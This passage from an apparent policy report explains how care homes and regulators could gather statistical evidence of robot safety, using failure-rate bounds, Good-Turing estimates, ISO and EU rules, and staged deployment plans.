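At a rate of one injury in 100,000 hours, this home would average one injury every five and a half years. It would take too long to establish such a rate from its own experience, so homes would need to pool their records. If one serious injury occurred while they collected those records, the bound would rise to about 4.74/T, and the homes would need 474,000 hours instead of 300,000.

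The calculation assumes that failures are independent, that conditions stay the same and that staff record every injury. If staff recorded only half of the injuries, the bound would double. Failures across 100 homes are not fully independent, because the robots run the same software and one bad update could affect all of them on the same day.

### Why a new site or update can void the result

Suppose a robot has made 3,000 deliveries without a failure, but only 30 of them at night. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.1 percent, but the bound for night deliveries is about 10 percent. A home that wants the robot mainly for nights therefore has only 30 relevant trials. Moving the robot to another building can also reduce the number of relevant trials if that building has more rugs, dimmer corridors or more residents with dementia.

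A software update changes the robot, so strictly speaking the count for the new version starts at zero. Engineers can sometimes justify keeping part of the old record. If an update changes only the speaker volume, earlier evidence about the arm should still apply. Keeping old evidence is harder to justify for a vision-language-action model, because retraining it on one task can change how it performs others.

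### How often something new happens

A clean safety record does not show whether a robot is still running into new kinds of trouble. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, addresses this directly. If a log contains N events, and N₁ of them are the only one of their kind, then

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

Suppose staff at a care home have logged 200 events, such as blocked doorways and dropped bottles, and 24 of them are of a kind seen only once. The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 24/200, or 12 percent. At two events a day, staff should expect a new kind about every four days.

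This works because each event in the log can be tested against the other 199. An event counts as a surprise if none of the others is of its kind, and testing all 200 events this way gives 24 surprises.

The estimate assumes that events are independent and that conditions do not change. If a robot fails to dock 40 times in one afternoon, the repeated failures make new events look rarer than they are. The result also depends on how staff sort events. If they file almost everything under "navigation problem", the estimate will be close to zero. If they record the rug, the hour and the resident's slippers each time, nearly every event will be unique. Staff should therefore agree on the categories before they start.

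Good-Turing measures how often events are new to the log, which differs slightly from how often they are unanticipated, because the designers may have prepared for an event that hadn't happened yet. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the next new event will be. But a falling estimate would be a good sign that most of what usually goes wrong in a home had already happened there. Staff would need to start a new log after a move or a major update.

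### What the safety standards cover

The main standard for care robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers robots that fetch and carry, support a person's body or transport people, but excludes medical devices, flying robots and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres per hour. It includes a section on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions, but the standard covers only intended use and reasonably foreseeable conditions. It also notes that no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts existed when it came out.

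ISO had little experience to draw on when it produced its 2014 standard. According to BSI, the British standards body, the market for service robots was at an early stage, and the standard did not cover the hazards of particular types of robot well enough. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, identified gaps in its coverage of public places and called for a new standard.

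The replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends the standard to commercial service robots and was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticized the proposed update for setting no limits, suggesting no test methods and having no means of enforcement. An earlier version, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), had a heading for verification and validation under autonomous decisions and most other hazards. But a maker can verify a robot thoroughly and still have no agreed figure for how safe it needs to be. Enforcement is up to governments, since ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

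ISO is also preparing a standard for robots that need power to stay upright, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, which takes part in the work, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028.

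Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out. It excludes homes, space, underground use and robots whose movement an operator fully controls, so it won't cover nearly any of the robots in this report. The draft refers readers to ISO 13482 for robots in homes. According to The Robot Report, an IEEE group has called for ways to measure stability, test methods and rules on how a robot should respond to a fall, for industrial, service and public uses.

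### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and design it to remove or reduce them before selling it. Drones fall mainly under aviation law. The regulation also excludes some household appliances, so whether it covers a home robot could depend on how the law classifies that robot.

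Manufacturers have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the instructions but results from readily predictable human behaviour. An older person leaning on a robot's arm to stand up would surely qualify. Forbidding this in the manual would not be enough if the designers could have made the arm safe to lean on.

The regulation also covers "self-evolving" behaviour, where a machine's behaviour or logic changes through learning. The risk assessment must include hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the intended changes. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess machines in which self-evolving, machine-learning software performs a safety function.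 It is less clear whether this requirement covers a neural network that stopped learning before it went on sale.

These limits could restrict improvisation, depending on how the manufacturer defines the task. A robot might be allowed to use a coin if its task is "tighten screws", but not if its task is "tighten screws with the supplied screwdriver". A broad definition gives the robot more freedom, but the manufacturer then has to assess many more hazards.

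Most of the safety requirements apply only under the conditions the manufacturer foresaw or in "foreseeable abnormal situations", although general principles of safe design apply in all cases. Some requirements may still help in unanticipated situations because they do not depend on the cause of a problem. For example, a lost connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must not drop what it is holding. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and can trigger protective movements, so a care robot could return a person to a supported position.

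The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. An update that the manufacturer planned can therefore fall outside the definition even if it makes thousands of hours of earlier evidence much less relevant.

AI in machinery was also due to come under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. The regulation also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in other regulated products. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect on machinery will depend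 on what the Commission writes.

Those requirements should include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. But they will apply only if the AI performs a safety function or could endanger people by failing, and the product also belongs to a category subject to outside assessment. The British government expects relatively few machines to meet these conditions at present. Devices that lift people belong to such a category only if someone could fall more than three metres, so lifting a person out of bed would not by itself put a care robot in one.

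| | Foreseeable misuse | Self-changing behaviour | Situations nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Covers reasonably foreseeable conditions | No separate section, but one on incorrect autonomous decisions | Outside its stated scope |
| Draft for balancing robots | Covers specified misuse that the maker can foresee | Not named in its scope | Outside its stated scope |
| Machinery Regulation | Makers must design for it | Must stay within the defined task and space | General design principles only |
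| AI Act's high-risk rules | Part of risk management | Safeguards for systems that keep learning | Monitoring and incident reports after sale |

None of these rules sets a maximum injury rate or a minimum number of operating hours for a care robot. A manufacturer could satisfy them with a careful risk assessment and still know very little about how often the robot will hurt someone.

### How the three sectors accept a robot

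Space agencies build too few copies of a rover to establish a low failure rate by running them, so they rely on written requirements, tests of parts and whole machines under launch vibration, vacuum and extreme temperatures, and review boards that question the results. This process is good at finding weaknesses that engineers know to look for, but InSight's mole met its requirements and still failed because those requirements were written for the wrong soil. Agencies also accept more risk when less depends on the machine. Ingenuity was a technology demonstration, and its loss would not have ended Perseverance's main mission.

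A fire department chooses which robot to buy, but the incident commander at a disaster often decides whether to use it. The commander in Erftstadt had little basis for that decision. Joint exercises beforehand would probably give commanders a better basis than another laboratory result would.

In elder care, the manufacturer typically declares that the robot meets the rules, and a care home or family decides whether to use it. Much of the practical evidence then comes from daily use, as in the Japanese homes where staff and residents largely stopped using robots within a few months. Homes may therefore spend money on a robot that creates too much work, and residents may be injured before anyone learns that it can drop them.

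| | Space agencies | Rescue services | Care providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Project managers and review boards | The buyer, then the incident commander | A care home or family, after the maker's declaration |
| Main evidence | Tests against requirements | Standard courses and exercises | Compliance with standards and short trials |
| Who bears most of the risk | The agency, if there is no crew | Trapped people and rescuers | The older person |
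| Chance to collect many hours | Poor | Fair in training, poor in disasters | Good, if homes pool records |

Care homes are in the best position to collect statistical evidence, and they probably need it most because their residents are frail and some cannot give informed consent. But the homes would have to share their records of robot operating hours and injuries.

### Widening use in stages

Staged deployment starts with a few low-risk tasks under close supervision and allows more as evidence accumulates. The plan below is an invented example for ten care homes with five robots each. The 50 robots together run for 500 hours a day.

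| Stage | Task | Supervision | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reminders and closed bottles in common rooms | A worker in the room | 3,000 hours, or 6 days |
| 2 | The same tasks in residents' rooms by day | A worker within a minute's reach | 30,000 hours, or 60 days; under 5 percent of events of a new kind |
| 3 | The same tasks at night | A remote supervisor, with staff on call | 300,000 hours, or 600 days |
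| 4 | Steadying residents as they walk | A worker within arm's reach | A separate record and a stricter limit |

The hours count only if the robot causes no serious injury and nobody has to step in to prevent one. Without the second condition, a robot could look safe because a worker kept catching falling bottles, and the next stage would remove the worker. Hours from one stage also don't count toward the next, since safe operation in common rooms by day is weak evidence of safety in bedrooms at night. At stage 4, supervision becomes closer again because a mistake could cause a fall.

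After an injury, the homes should keep the earlier hours and injuries in the calculation unless engineers have found and fixed the cause. A robot that seriously injured someone once in 1,000 hours on average would have a 5 percent chance of getting through any 3,000-hour period without an injury. If the homes started counting from zero after each injury, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts would be about 40 percent.

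A useful incident report records what happened, the conditions, the software version and who intervened. Care homes also need to record total operating hours. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to keep data for a year on the decisions of their safety software, but only so that authorities can check compliance on request, so other care homes would get no warning from it.

A plan also needs conditions for returning to an earlier stage, such as a serious injury, a move to a different building or a major update. Engineers could first install an update on five of the 50 robots, with a worker nearby. Those five would take 60 days to reach 3,000 hours. If an urgent safety fix has to go out sooner, the homes could limit the robots to simpler tasks until they have more evidence.

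### The cost of waiting for proof

Demanding strong evidence could keep useful robots away from people who need them. Residents of understaffed care homes already face falls, missed medicines and long waits for help. A manufacturer also can't collect 300,000 hours in care homes until its robots are allowed into them.

Suppose robots would prevent three serious injuries in every 100,000 hours and cause one. For 100 homes running a combined 5,000 robot-hours a day, a year's delay would mean about 36 more serious injuries. If the robots instead caused three and prevented one, the same delay would avoid about 36. The objection therefore depends on evidence about benefits as well as harm, and the home trials so far provide little evidence of either.

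Staged deployment largely removes the circular problem. The first stage needs only enough evidence to show that the likely mistakes are minor and that someone can stop them, and using the robot then produces evidence for the next stage. However, close supervision takes up the time of workers who are already in short supply. That is a good reason to choose first tasks that are useful even with a worker present, and to pay care homes for the extra work of a trial.

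Larger fleets will make evidence easier to collect. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that companies will ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. If that many robots each worked ten hours a day under similar conditions, they would accumulate 300,000 hours in less than half a day. But most of them will not work in care, and a fault in shared software could injure many people before anyone analysed the reports.

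The right amount of evidence also depends on what will happen without the robot. A resident who can get a drink from a care worker has little reason to accept an unproven robot. But if a gap in the rubble is too small or dangerous for a person, a rescue crew can reasonably send in a robot that breaks down on one run in three, as long as it won't endanger anyone trapped inside and nobody treats an unfinished search as proof that the gap is empty.
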